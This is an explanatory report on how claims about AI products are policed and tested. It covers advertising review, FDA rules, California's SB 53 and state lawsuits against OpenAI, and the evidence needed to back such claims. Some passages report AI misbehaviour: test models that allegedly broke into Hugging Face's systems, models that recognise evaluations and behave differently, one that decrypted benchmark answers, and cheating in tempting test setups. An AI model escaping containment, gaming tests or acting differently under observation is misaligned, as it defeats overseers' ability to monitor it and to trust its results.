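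The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division, which reviews claims on its own initiative or when a competitor complains, and can refer companies that refuse to cooperate to the FTC. In April 2025 it examined Apple's web page for Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for phones and computers. Apple had put "Available Now" above a list that included unreleased improvements to its assistant, Siri. The division found that footnotes about later release dates were not prominent enough, and recommended that Apple drop or change the claim. Apple disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations.

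Buyers had already sued Apple in a proposed class action, filed in California in March 2025, alleging that it had sold new iPhones on the strength of Siri features that did not exist. The plaintiffs did not have to show how well the features worked, because Apple had publicly delayed them. Class actions can put far more money at stake than a typical FTC settlement, so even a company as large as Apple has reason to worry about them. But they need many people who bought something because of the same claim, so they suit a phone advertised on television better than a chatbot whose users each ask it for something different.

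### AI products that are also medical devices

The FDA has reviewed the purpose of some AI products, such as software that looks for strokes on brain scans, so anyone can compare their marketing with their clearance. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs did this in a 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open*, using public clearance summaries and marketing material for 119 devices with AI or machine learning. They judged the marketing to be inconsistent with the clearance for 15 devices and debatable for another eight, together about one device in five.

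The study did not test any of the devices, so it does not show that the 23 devices worked badly, or that the other 96 worked as well as their makers said. The FDA's 2025 warning letters suggest that the agency has made little use of this kind of comparison for AI.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that may or may not count as a medical device. One guidance document covers software that helps clinicians make decisions. In 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device, provided, among other conditions, that clinicians can review the reasons for a recommendation and do not have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA had previously said that software offering only one recommendation would usually not qualify for the exclusion. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically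 appropriate and the other conditions are met.

The other document covers low-risk products for general wellness. The FDA widened it to include some wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure without piercing the skin, as long as the seller does not market them for diagnosing or managing a disease. The seller's wording therefore matters even more than before in determining which agency is in charge. A wristband that "helps you understand how sleep affects your blood pressure" may stay outside FDA review, while the same wristband sold to "detect hypertension" would need it. The FTC would still expect evidence that the readings were accurate.

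Chatbots that answer patients' questions cannot use the 2016 exclusion for clinical software, because it covers only advice to health professionals. Their makers rely on intended use instead. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records. OpenAI said the service was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Its general terms also tell users not to treat the system's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

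Such statements help to keep a product out of device law, but they are not decisive, because the FDA can also consider a company's advertising and other conduct. A developer that promoted its chatbot as a way to find out what a rash is would therefore weaken its position. FTC staff took a similar view of the acne app's disclaimer.

The warnings have also become rarer in chatbots' answers, where users would see them. In a 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues put the same health questions to successive generations of chatbots from several leading developers. About 26% of the answers in 2022 included a statement that the system was not a doctor or could not give medical advice, compared with about 1% in 2025. A person who asks about chest pain will now usually get a direct answer, and will learn only from the terms that the company does not intend it as a diagnosis.

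## How are claims that AI systems are safe policed now?

Federal law does not require AI developers to tell the public how dangerous their models are. A September 2025 California law, SB 53, requires this for the most extreme dangers. For everyday dangers, such as a chatbot harming a teenager, states rely on the same consumer protection laws they use against dishonest car dealers. Since June 2026, ten states have sued OpenAI over what it told the public about safety.

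### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 covers frontier developers, the companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, is above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

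Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the document that developers already publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, is enough if it contains all this.

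The list of intended uses is the closest AI equivalent to the purpose a device maker declares to the FDA. But no California official has to approve the list, and a developer can define the uses so broadly that no advertisement would go beyond them. A narrow list would be more useful to regulators because they could check advertisements against it. For example, a developer's report might exclude medical diagnosis while its advertisements promote the model for checking symptoms.

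The law lets each company set its own safety standard. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators before the final vote, noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that gives a novice significant help with a biological weapon, and another promises to "apply appropriate mitigations." A court could tell whether the first developer had broken its promise, but the second could defend almost anything it did. Because a company can face a penalty for failing to follow its framework, SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague ones. The duty to explain changes makes it harder to weaken a precise limit once it is published, because the company must justify loosening it in public.

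Developers may withhold material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which are exempt from public records law. The public therefore learns least about models that a company is still testing, which are the subject of the state's lawsuit against OpenAI.

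### A narrow ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misstating whether they are following their frameworks.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows this ban considerably. It covers only the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Harms from separate incidents are not added together, so if a chatbot gave dangerous drug advice to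 1,000 teenagers in separate conversations, a false statement about that danger would fall outside SB 53.

The ban also does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances." Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and an outside researcher later shows that it can. If the company ran sound tests and believed the results, it has not broken the law. If it skipped the tests or ignored a bad result, a sincere belief would not protect it.

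Medical device law has no such exception for misleading labeling. FTC law is stricter in a different way, because it also covers unsupported claims that turn out to be true, while SB 53 applies only to false or misleading statements.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the committee's analysis, they added the good-faith exception, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. OpenAI, with revenue of about $50 billion a year, takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable for it.

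New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles SB 53, and it also bans misleading safety statements by the large developers it covers. It is stricter than SB 53 mainly in its reporting deadline and penalties. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

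The RAISE Act has therefore never been enforced, and no penalty under SB 53 had been reported by early December 2026. The lack of reported penalties doesn't show that developers are complying, because SB 53 has applied for less than a year and the first public summary of incidents that developers reported to California is not due until 2027.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Attorney General James Uthmeier accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about the dangers of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). No court has yet decided whether any of these accusations, or those made by other states, are true.

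The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) sets OpenAI's public statements against what the state says was happening.

| What OpenAI told the public | What Florida says contradicts it |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version does not check ages, and parents can receive alerts only if the family has linked its accounts. Some teenagers died after ChatGPT gave them dangerous advice or encouraged them to harm themselves |
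| Safety is "core to our mission," and high-risk models go through extensive evaluation | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of months so that it could launch a day before a Google release |
| ChatGPT can help run a farm, repair a car and manage a user's health, and GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT has invented court cases and given wrong tax advice, and the advertisements did not warn that it makes mistakes |
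| A team working on the control of advanced AI would get 20% of OpenAI's computing power | The team got 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest hardware |

Buyers could rely on some of these statements more than others. A court might well treat "core to our mission" as puffery. The sentence about teenagers is more specific, and Florida's fraud claim centers on it. OpenAI could answer that "helps" is not a guarantee, but "by default" implies that the protection works without anyone switching it on, which is difficult if the system does not know the user is a teenager. Florida's allegation about missing age checks therefore contradicts the sentence more directly than the individual tragedies do, because a product can help keep most teenagers safe and still fail some of them terribly.

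Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Several studies it cites tested ChatGPT alongside other companies' chatbots, so their overall figures do not measure ChatGPT alone. In one, people who used a chatbot were no better at identifying a medical condition than people who did not. That undermines advertising that promotes ChatGPT for managing health, but it does not show that ChatGPT left those people worse off. The state claims direct knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. Its account of events inside the company comes largely from news articles, former employees and other people's lawsuits, and Florida will need documents or testimony to prove it.

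In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that the model could respond to unsafe requests with harmful content, including advice on committing crimes. Florida also cites this as evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger. OpenAI could reply that the report warned everyone. Both points have some force, but few people who see a commercial about a family farm will have read the report. The da Vinci robot's labeling similarly disclosed limits that patients seldom saw. Prescription drug rules address this problem by requiring advertisements to state the risks. Without such a rule, developers may conclude from Florida's approach that an honest technical report gives prosecutors evidence and earns them little credit.

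Four of Florida's ten claims rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, whose test for deception is much like the FTC's. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, meaning one where the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. The other claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community's health or safety. Florida is also asking the court to bar further misrepresentation of ChatGPT's risks.

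### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states shared lawyers and that large passages of the complaints were identical. The main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about products that were harmful. The states also accuse it of falsely calling ChatGPT trustworthy and reliable.

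The states describe a wider range of conduct as part of a false picture of safety. This includes OpenAI's nonprofit status, which they say it has largely abandoned, its unkept pledge on computing power, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that it claimed for its app. The age rating is probably the most useful of these to a regulator, because it is a definite claim about who can use the product safely and parents see it when they decide whether a child may install the app. OpenAI's corporate structure is much weaker evidence of whether ChatGPT will give a 13-year-old dangerous advice.

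To contradict these statements, the states cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly assisted with violence, failed to discourage suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or reinforced delusions. They also cite whistleblowers who said OpenAI was releasing models without enough safety testing. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reported that attorneys general announcing the suits alleged violations of their states' consumer fraud acts. Montana added a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa added one over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reported that the eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

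At the announcement, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted a recent interview in which Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark made OpenAI sound callous, but it could also help the company's defense, because Altman was publicly acknowledging that the product carries risks. Whether that matters depends on the audience, since a parent who saw "safe by default" in a social media post would not have learned the risks from the interview.

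OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, according to Bernard and Hendrix. When a coalition of states led by New York and California opened an investigation into its products in June, OpenAI said it was taking the concerns seriously and cooperating, and pointed to new protections for younger users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. These responses describe OpenAI's current practices, not whether its earlier statements were accurate when people relied on them. "Industry-leading" protections could also still be weak if other companies' protections are weaker.

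Nine states are making similar legal claims in nine courts, so judges could reach different conclusions about the same OpenAI statement. OpenAI would then have a strong reason to write its safety claims to satisfy the strictest state, much as a national advertiser does. A settlement with all the states could have the same effect without any judge deciding what "safe" means.

### California's case

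Florida and the eight other states mostly object to what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, but California sued on November 16, 2026, over what the company had said about its research. The suit followed a July incident in which OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

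The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes, which are computing environments sealed off from the outside world. The state calls these statements misleading to customers and the public. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks before the July incident and learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it.

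California also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections from models while it trains and experiments on them. This practice may be easier for OpenAI to defend, because researchers often have to test a model without the protections that make it refuse requests to find out what it could do in the wrong hands. Removing them does not contradict a statement about the protections in released products. But it makes the assurances about sandboxes and monitoring more important, since those were supposed to contain the risk while the other protections were off.

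OpenAI's statement that it learned of the incident from Hugging Face could help its defense, because a company that did not know its containment had failed was not lying about that failure. But the statement could also count against OpenAI, which should have noticed the failure before an outsider did if it had been watching its experiments constantly. California does not have to prove a deliberate lie, because its unfair competition law covers business practices that are likely to deceive people.

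The dispute may depend on what "constant oversight" means. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing. A company that does this could truthfully call its oversight constant, but most readers would imagine people watching. A court could consider the impression the statement left, as the FTC does with advertisements.

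Johnson's report, published on the day California sued, included no response from OpenAI. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. That accusation matters for the deception claim as well as the investigation, because comparing OpenAI's assurances with its practices requires records of those practices.

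### Why California turned to older laws

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, although the state accuses a large frontier developer of misleading the public about safety. The laws differ in several ways that may explain the omission.

Under SB 53, the state would have to connect OpenAI's statements to a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could then argue that it had made them reasonably and in good faith. Unfair competition law requires no minimum number of injuries and has no such exception. It also covers statements from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, which matters because California says OpenAI has repeatedly made assurances about its safeguards over the years. The state also wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53's main remedy is a fine.

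The older law can also produce larger penalties. Its limit is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, under the unfair competition law and a related false advertising law. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, for roughly 240,000 violations. The state would need to prove about 302 separate violations under SB 53, each penalized at the $1 million maximum, to reach the same amount.

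A nuisance claim can protect people and companies that were harmed without having relied on the seller's claims, because the state has to show a danger to the public, not a misled customer. Hugging Face was harmed in this way, as is a student wrongly accused by an AI detector. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported accusations that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and developed models that could put the public at risk.

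The caption alone does not rule out an argument based on SB 53, because California's unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state base a claim on a violation of another law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies is also close to what SB 53 was written for, since the act requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. The state would need to show that the policies in question were part of OpenAI's framework.

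EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, said of Florida's lawsuit, "No law has an AI exemption." The ten lawsuits support that view to the extent that states have not needed new laws to bring them. But under general laws, a court must work out what a reasonable person would understand by words like "safe" and "strict control." A company's published framework, if precise enough, gives the court something more definite to compare with the company's conduct.

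### Products, processes and promises

The disputed statements are about three different things, and each calls for different evidence.

| What the statement is about | Example from the lawsuits | Evidence that would test it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default | How often teenagers receive harmful answers | No agreed level of harm counts as "safe" |
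| The company's processes | OpenAI monitors its experiments constantly | Monitoring logs, staffing records and internal test reports | The company holds the records |
| Future conduct | A safety team will get 20% of computing power | Records of how much the team received | Breaking a promise does not prove that it was deceptive |

Claims about processes are the easiest to test, provided that the investigator can force the company to hand over its records. An investigator can check whether anyone was monitoring the experiment on a given weekend without knowing how dangerous the model was or deciding how much danger is acceptable. The FTC relied on this when it challenged Evolv's claim of "fully independent" testing. Dated records could similarly confirm or refute Florida's allegation that GPT-4o got one week of safety testing instead of months.

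But a true statement about a process may reveal little about the product. A developer can test a model for six months, report this accurately, and still release a dangerous model because the developer tested for the wrong things. Regulators who concentrated on process claims because they are easy to check could end up ensuring that developers describe their precautions accurately, but not that the precautions are adequate.

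Claims about the product matter most to users and are the hardest to test. Florida can point to terrible individual cases, but these cannot show how often the product causes harm or how it compares with others. The injury reports on the da Vinci had the same limitation. "Safe" means little without a comparison, as did "accurate" in the mole app cases.

OpenAI's pledge on computing power included a number, but whether the company kept the pledge depends heavily on its wording. Florida describes it as 20% of OpenAI's computing power and dates it to 2022. OpenAI's public announcement, in July 2023, was narrower, promising 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. A share of 1% or 2% in the first months would not necessarily have broken that promise, although OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. Even if OpenAI broke the pledge, the states would have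 a stronger deception case if they could show that it never intended to keep it, and companies do change their plans for honest reasons.

SB 53 avoids this difficulty for the promises it covers. Once a large developer has published its framework, it must follow that framework or publish a change, and the state does not have to prove what the company intended when it wrote it. Investigators can check the company's conduct against records. The duty applies only to catastrophic risk, so SB 53 does not hold a company to a promise to protect teenagers better next year.

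## What evidence would support a claim about a general-purpose AI system?

The states suing OpenAI have to argue about what "safe" means because nobody had agreed on how to measure it before ChatGPT went on sale. Some AI products, such as software that helps radiologists find breast cancer on mammograms, don't have this problem. In January 2026, *The Lancet* published the main results of a Swedish trial that tested one such program on about 106,000 women.

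### A claim that researchers tested properly

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned women in Sweden's breast screening program to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard there. In the other, AI software assessed each mammogram to decide whether one or two radiologists would read it, and helped them spot possible cancers.

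Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the software group and 73.8% in the standard group. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. Among women without cancer, 98.5% in each group got a clear result, so screening with the software found a larger share of cancers without a higher rate of false alarms.

Anyone can check these figures because the researchers specified what they were measuring. Advertisements that compare a chatbot to a human expert usually leave out that information.

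| Part of the claim | The mammography trial | "Our chatbot is as good as an expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Women in the Swedish screening program | Anyone, asking about anything |
| Task | Finding breast cancer on mammograms | Whatever the user types |
| Comparator | Two radiologists | An unnamed expert |
| Outcome | Cancers found at screening and cancers found later | No agreed measure |
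| Result that would count as failure | An interval cancer rate that might be more than 20% higher | None stated |

The last row concerns the trial's main question, whether the software would miss more cancers. Before analyzing the results, the researchers decided to call the software "non-inferior" only if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or 12% lower. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the software narrowly met this standard. A company that advertised "12% fewer missed cancers" would be overstating the evidence, because chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

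The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the software group and 262 in the standard group, but the software group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have been found at a later screening, or never. The software improved detection of invasive cancers but not of in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and this counts against that possibility. The published results do not settle the question or show whether fewer women died.

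The trial also did not test the software without radiologists or compare it with a single radiologist, which is the usual arrangement in the United States.

The researchers were more cautious about their earlier results than POM was about its juice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes their interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The researchers presented this only as evidence that detection had not fallen.

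Even a result this solid applies to only one version of the software. The trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, and two radiologists read a mammogram only if the program gave it the top risk score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* ran old mammograms through two versions and found that the newer version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version is probably better, but a seller who uses the Swedish results to promote it is citing a trial of a different product.

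Moving a system to a new hospital can also cause problems. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, and it found more cancers than the first radiologist had. They then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without using its results in patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold at which the software flags a mammogram.

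### What a general-purpose model lacks

Unlike mammography software, a general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a tester has to choose which requests to try, and the choice affects the result. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, OpenAI, 2026) warns that the prompts testers write by hand can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognize as tests. It suggests adding real conversations, which would help, but this year's conversations may not resemble next year's.

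General-purpose models also change faster than anyone can run a long trial. The Swedish researchers enrolled their first participants in April 2021 and published their main results almost five years later. The nonprofit METR published separate assessments of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months in 2026. Anthropic also releases each of these models in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users. A Mythos customer would learn very little from a test of how often Fable refuses dangerous requests.

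Test results also depend on which tools and memory testers connect to a model, whether they let it retry failed steps, and how much computing they let it use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cybersecurity test in which raising the computing cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher cap, so the test could show how the model performed on that budget but not the most it could do.

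An agreed outcome is the hardest thing to supply. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second threshold for biological and chemical weapons, the point at which a model can stand in for rare expert talent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's review of the system card, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. The Swedish researchers had set their 20% margin in advance, so nobody could accuse them of moving it. A developer that decides what counts as dangerous after seeing the score can always be accused of that, even if its judgment is sound.

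### A coding test that wore out

Developers have tried to solve the outcome problem with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. SWE-bench Verified, which was one of the most widely quoted, contains 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of each bug and the code as it stood at the time, and it passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see.

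OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, with three experts reviewing each problem for quality. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

Many of the hidden tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Because the audit covered only problems the model often failed, the flaw rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. But those 82 problems alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score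 at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure further progress.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. The bugs and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had one model question three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of problems or their official fixes, sometimes word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the description left out. It had apparently learned of the setting from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the industry's gain over the previous six months.

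A developer could therefore have reported its SWE-bench Verified score accurately and still given buyers a false impression of how well its model would fix their bugs. Retesting can also raise a score when the model has not changed. The research group Epoch AI upgraded its test setup that same month, and performance improved significantly as a result, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed."

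OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found less contamination but still some. Keeping a test secret helps only for a while. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports on a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In some runs, the model worked out which test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers.

### Models that notice the test

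A model that suspects it is taking a safety test might behave better than it otherwise would. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before and after release. In December 2026 it reported that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

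A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and dismiss it, or accept it and behave no differently, so 96% is not the share of runs that the test got wrong. Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring that share. Its reviewers used tools that read a model's internal states and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the system card gives little idea of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader knows that the audit results are off but not in which direction.

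Experiments suggest that what a model is told about a safety test can make it do better or worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured greatly improved its behavior if the description was right and greatly worsened it if the description was wrong.

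A small experiment on Anthropic's models fits that pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put models in a setting that tempted them to cheat, then added a line describing the setting as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely moved (57% to 53%). The added line disclosed the test's purpose as well as its existence, the kind of information that mattered in OpenAI's study. The work took a couple of days and covered one setting, and peralice calls it very tentative.

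Radiologists may also work more carefully when researchers are watching, but in a randomized trial this effect applies to both groups. An AI safety test usually has no comparison group in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen's study is useful because it supplied one.

### How many clean outputs prove a rare error rate?

Suppose a company sells software that summarizes medical records, as Pieces did, and wants to advertise a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000. It hires doctors to check summaries, and they find no severe errors. How many summaries do they have to check to support the claim?

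If the true rate of severe errors were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance that *n* summaries in a row had none would be 0.99999 to the power *n*. After 100,000 summaries that chance is still 37%, so a product that just missed the company's claim would have better than a one-in-three chance of a perfect record. The chance falls to 5% at about 300,000 summaries. The company would therefore need about that many summaries without a severe error to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

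One severe error raises the requirement to about 474,000 summaries, and two raise it to about 630,000. The company also has to choose the number in advance, because adding summaries until the figures look good gives it extra chances to pass, much as a developer gets extra chances by testing many variants and publishing the best score.

At five minutes per summary, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for a dozen doctors. If doctors catch only 80% of severe errors, the number of checks needed rises to about 375,000. Using another AI model as the checker would cost much less, but the company would have to know how many errors it misses. AISI faced this problem when it built an automated monitor to catch models cheating on its capability tests. It compared the monitor's results with examples that people had found and concluded that the monitor might still miss some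 cheating, so it treated its counts as minimums.

The summaries must also be a fair sample of what customers will get. Checks of last year's version at one hospital would not support a claim about another hospital this year. Someone also has to define "severe" before the checking starts.

Honest advertising is still possible despite these costs. To support a claim of fewer than 1 severe error in 1,000 summaries, a company needs only about 3,000 summaries with no severe errors, which one doctor could check in about six weeks. Many buyers would find that claim useful, but it would not be reassuring for a chatbot used on a huge scale. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a chatbot that answered a billion health questions would make about 10,000 severe errors.

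### What "98% accurate" means for the person accused

Workado advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but it was 53% accurate in the test that the FTC cited. A teacher can't work out from either figure alone how likely it is that a flagged essay was written by AI, because that also depends on what share of essays are written by AI.

Assume that the detector is equally accurate on human and AI text, and that AI wrote 10% of the texts it checks. Out of 1,000 texts, AI wrote 100 and people wrote 900.

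| | 98% accurate | 53% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts that it flags, out of 100 | 98 | 53 |
| Human texts that it flags by mistake, out of 900 | 18 | 423 |
| Share of all flags that are right | 84% | 11% |

If AI wrote 10% of the texts, a detector that is 53% accurate is hardly better than flagging texts at random, which would be right 10% of the time. Even at 98% accuracy, about one flag in six would be on a text written by a person. If AI wrote only 1% of the texts, two-thirds of the flags would be wrong at 98% accuracy. For 99% of flags to be right when AI wrote 10% of the texts, the detector would need to be about 99.9% accurate.

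Most positive results in breast screening are wrong too. In the Swedish trial's interim analysis, radiologists using the software called back about 22 of every 1,000 women for more tests, and about six of those had cancer. Doctors accept this because a recall leads to a better test. A student whose essay is flagged as AI-written may have no better test available. A detector's seller should therefore state, alongside the accuracy figure, how often its flags are wrong and what share of AI text that estimate assumes.

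### Claims that a developer could support today

Developers can still make honest, checkable claims about general-purpose models if they give up the general part. Here is an invented example for a coding model:

"In October 2026, version 3.1, running in our standard coding tool with a limit of $5 per task, fixed 310 of 500 bugs in Python projects. An outside laboratory wrote the problems, kept them private until the test and checked every fix. We made one attempt."

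The claim is much weaker than "expert programmer," but a rival or regulator could try to reproduce it. Its details all do some work:

- The version and date show when the claim expires. Once the company replaces version 3.1, it has to retest or stop using the figure.
- The tool and spending limit matter because either can change the score.
- The number of problems shows how precise the result is. With 310 successes out of 500, the true rate for bugs like these is probably between 58% and 66%.
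- Private, newly written problems reduce the risk that the model has seen the answers.
- The number of attempts lets readers discount a lucky one.

OpenAI's playbook asks outside testers to report the claim they set out to test, the system they tested, the budget, and how they looked for cheating and contamination. It would also be a good template for advertisers.

The hypothetical claim covers bugs in Python but not in other programming languages. It also does not show that the model is as good as a human engineer, because no engineers attempted the same problems under the same limits. A buyer whose code is unusual should still try the model on it before signing a contract, just as the British hospitals had to adjust Google's software to their own patients.

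Developers can describe safety work in the same way. A company could truthfully advertise that 20 named specialists spent 500 hours trying to make its model help with a biological weapon, and that they reported three methods that worked, which the company has since blocked. That supports a claim about what those specialists found in that time, but not the claim that "our model cannot help build a biological weapon," because a cleverer or better-funded attacker might find a fourth method.

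### Is outside safety testing ready for advertisements?

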